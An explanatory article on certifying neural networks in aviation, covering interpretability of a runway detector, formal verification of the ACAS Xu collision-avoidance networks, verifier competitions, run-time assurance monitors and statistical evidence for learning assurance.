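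Air traffic researchers have not settled on any of these methods. Project Bluebird, a partnership of the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and the UK air navigation provider NATS, has trained a reinforcement-learning agent to recommend turns and altitude changes in simulated en route airspace. A case study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, reports that the agent has about 8,320 parameters, fewer than a single ACAS Xu network, and lists the explanation methods as "under investigation". One candidate is to monitor the agent's estimate of future reward, which might drop when traffic becomes difficult. But the reward also depends on how closely aircraft keep to their routes, so the link between a low estimate and safety would need testing.

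### Taking a runway detector apart

*Mechanistic interpretability* examines a network's internals to try to find out how it computes its answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets out three steps: splitting the network into components, describing what each does, and checking the descriptions.

Explanation methods can work well on very small networks. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) trained a network to play the video game Pong while discouraging long connections, which left a diagram that people could inspect. The diagram showed a strong connection to the position of the opponent's paddle. The opponent always follows the ball, so the network could use the paddle as a substitute for the ball, and would play badly against anyone who played differently.

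Neural networks for aviation vary greatly in size. The taxiing controller in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) has 32 hidden units and takes images of 8 by 16 pixels. The taxiing network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) has about 100 layers and more than two million parameters.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger network, with roughly 21 million parameters. The network is a *vision transformer*, which divides an image into patches (here 256) and represents each as a list of numbers (here 384). It uses these lists to locate the four corners of a runway. On test images, its median error was 1.9 pixels and its mean error was 4.4. From several kilometres away, an error of more than two pixels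 can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres.

The Stanford researchers used an algorithm to find recurring patterns in the lists. It found 512 "atoms", and each patch's list is nearly a weighted sum of just eight of them. The images came from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite photographs. The researchers ranked the atoms by how evenly they appeared across the four sources and split them at the median. The more evenly spread half counted as *content*, such as runway edges and threshold markings, and the other half as *style*, such as the texture of a particular simulator.

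By Valentin and colleagues' measure, the final stage of the network relied on content atoms for 82% of its result. This is encouraging, but part of the 82% may follow from how the measure is defined. It counts how often an atom appears, and an atom found in all four sources will tend to appear more often than one found in a single source. A version of the network trained from scratch scored almost the same, 80%, even though its mean error was 7.4 pixels. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the score cannot explain the difference in accuracy between the two versions.

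They also built a monitor that checks whether the expected atoms are present before anyone uses the network's answer. Given one image with a runway and one without, the monitor ranks them correctly about 96% of the time using only 34 atoms. The images without a runway were crops that left out all four runway corners, which is an easier test than a runway half hidden by fog.

Of the three steps, this work covers splitting the network's final representation into parts and giving each part a rough label. Most of the checking remains to be done, because the researchers have not yet removed atoms one at a time to see how the answer changes. If all four sources happened to show clear skies, an atom that depended on clear skies would be mistaken for one that represents content. Valentin and colleagues state that it is not yet possible to fully explain every decision in a deep network. An engineer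 can learn something about what such a network represents, but cannot yet replace the missing low-level requirements.

### Does assurance need explanations?

EASA's first AI roadmap, published in 2020, made explainability one of the building blocks of trustworthy AI. Vidot and colleagues reason that a network lacks the trace that explains conventional code, so a critical function may need some other explanation to give confidence in it. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) also calls explanation methods a promising way to bridge the gap between AI and certification.

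The best argument for this view is that test data can have the same flaw as the training data, in which case testing won't reveal the network's mistake. In an old and possibly invented story, a tank detector learned to recognise the time of day because all the photographs of tanks were taken during the same hours. It would score very well on test photographs from the same collection. *Explainable AI* (2026) argues that explanation tools can reveal whether a model relies on physically meaningful features, though it grants that a perfect model would not need them for certification.

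The snow, the traffic cone and the Pong paddle all support this argument, but they are all cases of finding a fault. A clean-looking map or a plausible set of concepts does not show that no fault exists, and the sanity checks and the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues make it hard to see how one could. Explanation methods look more like an extra kind of test than a substitute for a trace.

Daedalean's *Explainable AI* (2022), by contrast, rejects the idea that explanations could let developers apply DO-178C to neural networks. It says developers should instead demonstrate *generalisation*, meaning that a network performs as well on new data as on the data used to develop it, and measure any gap between development data and real operation. Daedalean's joint report with EASA warns that explanation methods applied blindly can create false confidence, partly because people notice what confirms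 their expectations.

The experiments on faithfulness support this warning. But a demonstration of generalisation holds only if the data represent the conditions the aircraft will meet, and Cima and colleagues call an incomplete specification of those conditions one of the most common pitfalls in machine learning. They suggest using explanation methods to look for such omissions, so even the report that Daedalean co-wrote includes a use for these methods. The report also describes the data, the training process and the statistical argument together as a system-level explanation. That explanation may well show a certifier why errors should be rare, but it would not show an investigator why the network mistook a cone for a helicopter.

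Rudin proposes avoiding the problem by using models that people can understand from the start, at least where the stakes are high. If an explanation matched a network in every case, it could replace the network. Otherwise, it is wrong in some cases, with no indication of which ones. The usual objection is that models people can understand are less accurate.

For control tasks with a few meaningful inputs, the loss in performance can be small or zero. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports trees that match or beat a neural network on standard tasks. These trees have gradual splits, though, so several branches contribute to each answer. The paper also converts them into ordinary yes-or-no trees and reports that these earn up to seven times more reward than another tree method, but that figure is not a comparison with a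 network. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that trees trained directly can compete with trees that imitate a network, so developers may not need a network even to train the tree.

Collision avoidance supports Rudin's argument even more strongly. The decision diagrams of Boniol and colleagues reproduce the ACAS Xu table's advisories exactly, while the neural networks do not, so the networks are less accurate here. But a diagram that takes up megabytes is not readable, because nobody could hold it in mind as they could a ten-line rule.

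Rudin's position is much harder to defend for vision, because the inputs are pixels rather than a few meaningful quantities. Cima and colleagues exclude inherently interpretable models because they assume these could not perform well enough on vision tasks. They do not measure the loss in performance, but the assumption is plausible.

Developers can still limit what the network does. In the taxiing system described in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, the network only estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. A conventional controller, which engineers can read and trace, turns these estimates into steering commands. If the aircraft leaves the taxiway, an investigator can compare the estimates with the aircraft's true position and heading to see whether the network or the controller caused the error. The reason for a bad estimate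 may still be unknown.

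## What can be proved or enforced without an explanation?

Engineers may be able to rule out some of a network's answers even if they cannot explain them or interpret the network's weights. In *formal verification*, they try to prove mathematically, before flight, that the network never gives a certain answer under certain conditions. In *run-time assurance*, a simpler program takes over during flight when the aircraft is about to do something it must not do.

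### A proof with two neurons

A verifier takes a network and a stated property, such as "if another aircraft is close and straight ahead, the network always advises a turn", and searches for an input that breaks the property. If it finds one, engineers can run the network on that input and see the failure. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the range being checked, including those nobody tested.

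The search is possible because most of these networks use the function max(0, x), known as a *rectified linear unit* or ReLU. A ReLU is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its input unchanged. Once a verifier fixes which units are on, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so standard algorithms can find its largest and smallest possible outputs. The network is therefore *piecewise linear*, but the search is difficult because the number of pieces can double with every unit.

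Suppose a tiny network has to report how far an aircraft is from the taxiway centreline. Its input x is the aircraft's position in metres, positive to the right of the line and negative to the left, and it computes:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5 when the aircraft is within 1 metre of the line. The method that needs the least computation, *interval bounding*, passes the range of the input through the network one layer at a time. If x is between −1 and 1, then h₁ and h₂ are each between 0 and 1, so y must be between 0 and 2. This neither proves nor disproves the property, because the upper bound of 2 is above 1.5. The bound is loose because the method treats the two neurons as independent, although they can never both be 1.

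The verifier therefore splits the range at zero and tries again:

- For x from 0 to 1, h₂ is off and h₁ is at most 1, so y is at most 1.
- For x from −1 to 0, h₁ is off and h₂ is at most 1, so y is again at most 1.

The property now holds in both halves, which completes the proof. If the property had been that y never exceeds 0.8, further splitting could not have proved it, and the search would have found a counterexample such as x = 0.9.

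### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

Each of the 45 networks that researchers trained to replace the ACAS Xu table has 300 ReLU units, each either on or off, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier that avoids checking most of them. It lets a unit's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU rule, and splits the unit into on and off cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. In the worst case, the running time still grows exponentially because the problem is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast on every instance.

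The researchers checked ten properties. In these networks, the advisory with the lowest score is the best one, and "clear of conflict" means no turn is needed.

| Situation and required output | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Held in 41 networks; ran out of time on 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | Held in 1 network; violated in 35 | 23 hours |
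| Intruder directly ahead (two properties): never "clear of conflict" | Held in all 42 networks checked | 8 hours and 3 hours |
| Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | Held in the 1 network checked | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Ran out of time | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated in the 1 network checked | 11 hours |

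The three remaining properties each concerned a single network and held, after between 6 and 50 hours.

The violation after "weak left" was a real fault, because the network's output differed from the table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations of the second property were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may continue to turn even when the intruder is far away. The property itself was wrong, much as a requirement can be wrong under DO-178C.

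Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to the inputs could alter the advisory at five arbitrary points in one network. At one point, they proved in four hours that no change of up to 0.1 in any input could alter it. At another, a change of 0.05 could alter the advisory. These results apply only around the chosen points. The researchers could prove such stability for all inputs at once only on small networks.

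### From one advisory to a whole encounter

None of these properties rules out a collision. ACAS Xu picks a new advisory every second, and it can advise a sensible turn too late or reverse it ten seconds later. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore argues that a proof of safety must account for how the aircraft move.

Researchers had already written such proofs about the advisories of ACAS X for airliners. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the form of the safety theorem:

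(init ∧ L⁻¹) → [((advisory; ?L⁻¹ ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

L⁻¹ describes the situations in which a pilot could follow an advisory indefinitely without needing another. By the theorem, the aircraft will not collide if the encounter starts in such a situation and the system always either keeps its advisory or issues a new one that meets the same condition. This guarantee depends on assumptions about things such as the pilot's reaction time.

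The theorem describes a safe region, so somebody still has to check whether the table's advisories fall inside it. In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues compared such a region with a version of the ACAS X table then in development and found cases in which the table's advisory conflicted with the theorem. The comparison gives engineers a precise list of situations to examine, though a conflict does not mean that the aircraft would collide, because a later advisory might still separate them.

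The neural networks have a more serious problem. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that aircraft following the 45 networks would never come within 500 feet of an intruder at the same altitude. They assumed perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. Their method rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid, starts from every possible near-collision, and works backwards one second at a time to check whether a normal encounter could lead to one.

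It usually found one in less than a minute, and the original networks failed in the same way without the rounding. In one encounter, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as the intruder came within range, about ten nautical miles away, but could not get clear in time. In a more worrying encounter, the intruder was approaching from behind, and the aircraft was already moving out of its path when the networks turned it back. In a third, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision, as the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft and the value of its bearing jumped from −180 to 180 degrees.

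In all 42 cases that Reluplex checked, the networks had passed the test of never advising "clear of conflict" for an intruder directly ahead. Random simulation would have been a poor way to find these failures. In batches of 1.5 million encounters, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near-collisions when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude. When the vertical separation was changing, they found one near-collision in roughly 14 batches. The risk ratios used to compare ACAS X with TCAS could also hide the second encounter, since a system can prevent many collisions and still cause a few new ones.

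The researchers did prove the rounded version of the system safe when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. That is faster than an airliner normally cruises, so the proof is little use for most uncrewed aircraft. The networks were also an early prototype. The results do not show whether the original table would have avoided the same near-collisions.

### How far verification has come

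Researchers have held a yearly competition for neural network verifiers since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 sets.

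The ACAS Xu properties are no longer difficult to check. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 combinations of property and network within a limit of 116 seconds per combination, including the one property that Reluplex could not settle at all. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47, at least 35 of which concern the behaviour that the developers had decided to accept. The first property took Reluplex an average of nearly three hours per network. α,β-CROWN, the winning tool in 2026, needed about two seconds for the first network, though on different hardware.

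Verifiers can also handle much larger networks. The largest in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. But the same tool proved only 123 of 200 properties for two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, after the organisers had removed the easy cases. The type of network, its training and the size of the permitted change to the image can matter more than the number of parameters. In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the problems, but both reports describe verification as an open problem.

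The verifiers themselves make mistakes. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. One tool reported proofs of all 200 vision-transformer properties and received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. The designers of that set warn that it may not expose false proofs, because they filtered out most cases with known counterexamples. For an avionics developer, a false proof would be much worse than a timeout. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions could require tools to output their proofs, so a separate program could check them.

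Rounding can also undermine a proof, because many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs it rounds its results. A property proved by only a narrow margin could therefore fail on the aircraft.

### Why "runway" is hard to verify

The ACAS Xu properties are easy to write down because each input is a distance, an angle or a speed. Other aviation networks also take physical measurements as inputs. Those that Collins Aerospace contributed to the competition estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part from its sensor readings, and seven tools settled all 62 of their properties. A runway detector's inputs are pixels, so engineers cannot state its properties in terms of such measurements.

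Verification of an image classifier usually starts from an image with a known label and proves that no small change to it can alter the network's answer. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) applies this method to runway images and to the distortions that appear when a camera views a flat surface from a different angle. The researchers shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels so that current verifiers could handle the problem. They labeled an image as showing a runway if the runway covered more than 25 pixels, and as showing none if it covered less than one. They excluded everything in between, such as a distant runway covering ten pixels, and used only images that the network had classified correctly. Such a proof can show that the network is stable around images it already gets right, but not that it will work at an airport that looks different from all of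 them.

Another method attaches an image-generating network to the network being checked. One set of competition problems does this with a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The inputs become the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings, so engineers can state properties in physical units. Each property requires the steering output to stay within a margin of a simple linear formula over some region of these inputs. Nine tools settled all 60 properties, and 59 held. This is close to proving that a simple explanation of the network is faithful, which LIME cannot do. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so engineers would need other evidence that these include whatever a real camera will capture.

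### Letting a simpler program take over

Run-time assurance accepts that a network may be wrong and limits the consequences. It developed from the *Simplex architecture*, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. The design has four parts:

- a complex function, which may contain a neural network and normally controls the aircraft;
- a monitor, which checks whether the aircraft is approaching a safety limit;
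- a backup, which can do something simple and safe, such as stop and hover;
- a switch, which gives control to the backup when the monitor calls for it.

Conventional aircraft have used similar arrangements. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The secondary controller keeps the airplane within the limits of the simpler design.

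The standards body ASTM International covers this pattern for aircraft in its standard F3269. According to *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026), the standard's monitor switches to a safe controller, which may make the aircraft loiter or end the flight. The monitor and the complex function can have different assurance levels, so a neural network no longer has to meet the highest level, which is the main attraction for anyone who wants to fly one. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) explains that the monitor, switch and backup must meet a higher level than the function they supervise. Developers can write all three as conventional software and trace every line.

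The arrangement fails if the parts are not separate. If the monitor gets the aircraft's position from the same faulty processing as the network, both will have the same wrong position.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two variations on the basic design. In one, filters adjust the complex function's commands gradually instead of switching abruptly. In the other, the system repeatedly computes a complete escape path during flight, checks that it is safe, and keeps the latest safe one ready, so it does not need a backup controller verified in advance.

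### When must a geofence monitor act?

The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. *Certified Control* uses the term *recovery region* for the states from which the backup can always keep the aircraft safe. The monitor should switch to the backup when the aircraft reaches the edge of that region.

Take a drone that must stay inside a *geofence*, a boundary defined by coordinates. (The numbers here are only illustrative.) It is flying straight at the boundary at 20 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. Half a second passes between the monitor's decision and the start of braking, and the measured position may be wrong by 5 metres. If the drone holds its speed during the delay, the distance it needs is

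vt + v²/2a + e = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/8 + 5 = 65 metres

But the complex function, which may misbehave, still controls the drone during that half-second. In the worst case, it accelerates the drone towards the fence at 4 metres per second squared. The drone then travels 10.5 metres before braking and reaches 22 metres per second, so it needs another 60.5 metres to stop. With the position error, the total is 76 metres, so the monitor must act 3.8 seconds before the drone would reach the fence at its original speed.

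At 40 metres per second, the same calculation gives 246 metres, or just over six seconds. A fixed warning time would therefore be too short for a fast drone or needlessly long for a slow one. An airplane that cannot hover would have to turn instead. At 40 metres per second in a 30-degree bank, the turn alone takes about 280 metres.

This calculation does not depend on how the network works. A reviewer can trace "stay inside the fence" to the formula, the code and the tests, and can question each assumption. For example, if a tailwind halves the drone's braking relative to the ground, the monitor will switch too late even though its code is correct. The safe margin also prevents the drone from flying towards the boundary at full speed in the outer 76 metres of its permitted area. Some situations have no safe backup. A landing aircraft can usually climb away and try again, but perhaps not if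 it is almost out of fuel.

### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

A different kind of monitor checks whether the network is working within its *operational design domain* (ODD), the range and distribution of conditions specified for a learned component. Some limits are easy to check. If the ODD requires daylight and a distance of less than 6 kilometres from the runway, a clock and a navigation receiver are enough. Checking whether an image resembles the training data closely enough is much harder and usually requires a separate statistical model.

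Such a monitor can miss unfamiliar conditions or raise a false alarm in familiar ones. Suppose one approach in 1,000 falls outside the ODD, and the monitor misses 5% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. In 100,000 approaches, it would catch 95 of the 100 outside the ODD. It would also raise 999 false alarms, more than ten for every correct one. Raising the alarm threshold would give crews fewer false alarms, but the monitor would then miss more approaches outside the ODD.

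An assessor needs both rates at the threshold the aircraft will use. The Stanford monitor that looks for expected "atoms" in runway images, for example, has a ranking score of 96%, but an assessor can't work out either rate from that score.

A network can also estimate its own uncertainty, but Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, warn that these estimates may be confidently wrong on unfamiliar images. They therefore check the network's answer against the known shape of the runway, using a method adapted from satellite navigation:

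1. The network estimates where the four runway corners are in the image, and how uncertain each estimate is.
2. A conventional program finds the aircraft position and orientation that fit those corners best.
3. It calculates where the corners should appear from that position.
4. It compares these points with the network's estimates, allowing for the stated uncertainties, and rejects the result if the mismatch is too large.

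The runway's four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation account for six numbers, leaving two to check for inconsistencies. If the network's uncertainties are accurate, rejecting results with a mismatch score above 9.2 should cause a false alarm about 1% of the time. On ordinary test images, the scores followed the predicted distribution closely. A simulated mistake, in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, produced scores clearly separate from the normal ones. No miss rate was reported, and only this kind of mistake was tested.

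Even a short monitor needs careful review. The published algorithm computes a probability density and rejects the result if the density is high, which would discard the best matches, although the accompanying text describes the test correctly.

### When there is no simple check

The main objection to run-time assurance is that it works best where it is least needed. A geofence monitor can compare a drone's position with a map. But to check whether a neural network has missed another aircraft in a camera image, a monitor would have to detect the aircraft itself. If a simple program could reliably find it in the image, the neural network would be unnecessary.

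One reply is to use a different kind of sensor. Radar can detect an aircraft that a camera has lost in the sun's glare, and satellite navigation with a runway database can show roughly where the runway should be. This works only if the second sensor is good enough and does not fail in the same conditions as the first. Adding the second sensor may also remove part of the reason for the network if the developers chose a camera because the aircraft could not carry radar or because satellite signals might be unavailable.

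The other reply is to check whether the answer is consistent with itself, with earlier images or with known geometry, as Valentin and colleagues do. They acknowledge that their check becomes weaker when the errors at the four corners are related, and fails if those errors match perfectly. If the network mistook a parallel runway of the same size for the correct one, all four corners would be consistent with each other and would pass the check.

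Consistency checks are also better at catching a wrong answer than a missing one. If a network reports a runway, a monitor can check the reported corners for consistency. If the network reports no runway, the aircraft can abandon the approach, which is normally safe. But if a network reports no traffic, the monitor has nothing to check, and continuing may be the most dangerous option. The case for run-time assurance is therefore much stronger for limiting where an aircraft flies than for confirming what its networks detect.

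Both approaches guarantee stated properties under stated assumptions. A certifier can be sure from a proof that a network always advises a turn when an intruder is straight ahead, but the proof doesn't show why the network advises left rather than right. If the drone's monitor takes control 76 metres from the fence, an investigator can find the full reason for the switch in its log, but not why the network was flying towards the fence.

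## What evidence is offered in place of traceability?

A monitor can limit the harm a network does, but someone still has to decide whether the network is good enough to install. EASA's approach is *learning assurance*, a set of planned activities that give confidence in the data, training and performance of a learned component. When its first guidance came out for comment, Aviation Today (2021) quoted the agency as saying that assurance should shift to whether the data are correct, complete and representative, and to the learning and its verification. EASA sees the main challenge as guaranteeing that a network trained on sampled data will also perform adequately on data it has never processed.

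### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that runs down one side from requirements to code and up the other through tests. For learned components, they draw a W, where the middle peak is a check of the trained network before they convert it to run on the aircraft. Cima and colleagues trace the W to CoDANN, the first joint project of EASA and Daedalean, which ended in March 2020.

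In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel built a network that finds airport signs in images from an airplane's forward-facing camera. In its simplest version, the system reads signs out to a pilot who can also see them, so a failure would be minor and Level D is enough.

1. Engineers write the requirements and define the ODD. The network had to recognise signs less than 75 metres away, in normal light and clear visibility, and get at least 95% of them right. (The researchers chose the numbers arbitrarily.)
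2. They turn the ODD into data requirements, such as which airports, weather and times of day the images must show.
3. They collect and label the data. Here a script moved a virtual camera around four airports in a flight simulator and calculated each label from the sign's known position. The researchers kept 500 of about 1,000 images, and labelled about 50 real frames by hand from videos of taxiing airplanes.
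4. They choose the architecture, the training settings and the measures of success, and divide the data. The researchers used 55% of the simulated images for training, 15% for *validation* (comparing versions during development) and 30% for testing.
5. They train the network, adjusting the settings until it does well on the validation images.
6. They verify the trained network on the test images. This is the middle peak of the W.
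7. They implement it for the aircraft's processor, which may mean removing some weights or storing them with fewer digits.
8. They verify it on that hardware, checking its speed, its use of memory and whether it is still as accurate as before.
9. They check independently that the data met the requirements and that everyone used them correctly, and then test the complete system by conventional methods.

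The researchers tested only on a PC and left the seventh and eighth steps to existing methods. The sixth step took several attempts because the network at first did worse on the test images than on the validation images. They examined the failures, found that some conditions had too few training images and some signs were labeled in slightly the wrong place, and corrected both. They also enlarged the data set from 100 images to 500. The final network scored above 99% on the simulated and real test images together.

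This was sensible engineering, but it weakens the final score because the test images had already helped shape the network. Cima and colleagues warn that developers who evaluate several models on one test set must control the process carefully or they may invalidate any guarantee about new data. A network that gets 1% of images wrong has a 13% chance of passing a 200-image test without an error. If engineers try ten such networks whose errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 76%.

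### Which trace links survive?

Learning assurance restores part of the traceability that DO-178C requires. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues describe a later version of the sign recogniser, for which they tagged every image with the data requirements it meets. Their software then produced a matrix of these links and a chart of how many images covered each requirement. They also put the data under version control so engineers could recover the exact images used to develop a given network.

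| Link | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| System requirement ↔ requirement on the network | Often, since people write both |
| Data requirement ↔ images | Yes, through tags |
| Data version ↔ model version | Yes, through version control |
| Trained network ↔ code on the aircraft | Yes, since the code carries out a known calculation |
| Requirement ↔ weight | No |
| Weight ↔ test case | No |

Even in this small case, the links to the data let a reviewer find two mismatches by reading two tables, without knowing anything about the network. The system must recognise signs up to 75 metres away, but the data requirements call only for images taken from 10 to 16 metres. They also call for images with fog and snow, although the system requirement specifies clear visibility.

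A dataset can cover every individual condition and still miss combinations of them. For example, a chart could show many images in fog and many at dusk even if no image shows fog at dusk. The data requirements list three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset, which makes 1,296 combinations. The 500 simulated images from the earlier work must have covered less than 40% of them.

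Showing that the data represent real operations is harder. EASA commissioned a two-year project on such questions, MLEAP, from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) explains that an objective estimate of representativeness would require knowing the full extent and distribution of what the system will encounter, which engineers usually don't know. The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness. None of the methods it tried could isolate even a few of them, so experts still had to interpret the results.

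Developers also need extra examples of rare conditions for the network to learn them, which makes the data less representative. Suppose snow accounts for 1% of operations but a quarter of the test images, and the network gets 4% of snow images and 0.1% of the others wrong. Its error rate is about 1.1% on the test set but 0.14% in service. Engineers can correct for this by reweighting the results if they know how often it snows.

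Werner and colleagues still consider tracing the operational domain through the ODD to the network a key challenge. They note that EASA sets objectives for this work, but that there are no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use.

### How many hours without a failure?

Since no link explains what the weights will do, much of the argument rests on tests. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still plausible, engineers set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

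(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A run of n trials without a failure gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. The same formula works for hours of operation if failures occur at a constant rate.

| Target per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft flying nonstop | 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 34 years | 5 weeks |
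| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 1,000 years |

A single failure raises the required test hours by more than half, to about 4.7 divided by the target rate. Testing can plausibly support a target of 10⁻⁵, at least with simulation or a large fleet that carries the system without acting on its output. It cannot support 10⁻⁹, which would require three billion hours without a failure. Developers of conventional software don't test for that long either, but they also have traceability as evidence.

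The sign recogniser falls far short of even the easiest of these targets. If it had got all of its roughly 200 ordinary test images right, the upper bound on its error rate would still be 1.5% per image. At the camera's minimum rate of ten images a second, that bound would allow 540 wrong answers in an hour of images with signs in view.

The calculation also depends on engineers drawing the trials from the conditions the aircraft will meet, in the right proportions. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report by GE researchers for the FAA, uses a small network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading relative to the runway centreline. A version trained only on morning images had a mean squared error of 2.3 on new morning images and 103 on night images, so engineers could not have found the night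 error by running more morning tests.

The trials must also be independent. A camera records thousands of images during one landing, but they share the same runway, light and weather, so a million images from 100 landings may provide little more evidence than 100 trials. The results also apply to only one version of the network, so after retraining it, engineers must justify counting earlier trials.

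Recognising a failure also requires a correct answer to compare with. Even an accurate overall rate does not show which cases fail. In *MLEAP*, a summary of the project, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues question what 95% accuracy means without knowing how the other 5% are distributed. The average would offer little reassurance if the errors were all on red "do not enter" signs.

### What do generalisation bounds add?

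A test measures performance on a sample of new data. A *generalisation bound* is a mathematical limit on how much worse a network can do on new data than on the data used to develop it. The simplest bound treats training as a choice from a finite set H of possible networks. With probability 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where |H| is the number of networks that training could have produced and n is the number of independent training examples. The more networks there are to choose from, the more likely it is that one fits the examples by luck, so the allowance grows.

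The GE report's network has 2,290 parameters, and its developers trained it on 179,327 images. If each parameter takes 32 bits, there are 2⁷³²⁸⁰ possible networks, so ln|H| is about 50,800. If an estimate more than a metre off counts as an error, the formula shows with 95% confidence only that the error rate on new images is at most 38 percentage points higher than on the training images. That bound is far too loose to be useful, even though the network is tiny. For a runway detector with 21 million parameters and a million training images, the bound exceeds 1,500 percentage points, although no error rate can be above 100%.

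A separate test set gives a much smaller allowance, because engineers finalize the network before testing it, so |H| is effectively 1. With the GE network's 26,396 test images, the allowance falls to about 0.75 percentage points. Even this figure is optimistic, because the images were not independent. They came from a simulator that recorded one frame a second on a single runway.

More sophisticated bounds depend on how training behaves and which network it produced. CoDANN classified the available methods, and MLEAP updated the list and tried several on aviation tasks. Belkacem and colleagues report that some gave precise results for moderately sized networks, which adds confidence that performance on the test data will persist. The results for deep networks were inconclusive. Some measures based on the size of the weights gave worse scores to networks that generalised better.

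These bounds all assume that new data come from the same distribution as the development data. They can show that a network has not merely memorised its examples, but not that the examples cover relevant conditions such as fog at dusk. MLEAP recommends supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulated scenarios and analysis of individual errors.

### From Level D to Level C with two networks

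In the Level D case for the sign recogniser, the developers treat the trained network as DO-178C's low-level requirements, and the training data and written requirements together as its high-level requirements. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so the developers do not have to trace the weights to the requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a developer can meet every Level D objective by reviewing the requirements and data and testing the network. Their conclusion assumes that the safety assessment was right to classify a failure as minor because the pilot can look out of the window.

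Level C again requires the objectives that a network cannot meet. The version for this level can brake automatically if the airplane is about to pass a stop sign without permission. Dmitriev and colleagues built it with two networks and a conventional monitor that compares their outputs. One network has a 19-layer core and finds and classifies signs in one step. The other has 50 layers and works in two steps, first proposing regions that may contain a sign and then classifying them. Different people developed the two networks in different programming languages, using images from different flight simulators. Under an established system design principle, two dissimilar Level D components with a monitor can together support a Level C function.

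The analysis covers 23 objectives that Level C adds. The researchers count 14 as met directly and four as met by testing the network on a PC rather than on the aircraft's hardware. They use the two-network design to justify the other five, which include tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones and measuring structural coverage, so the second network takes the place of the missing trace.

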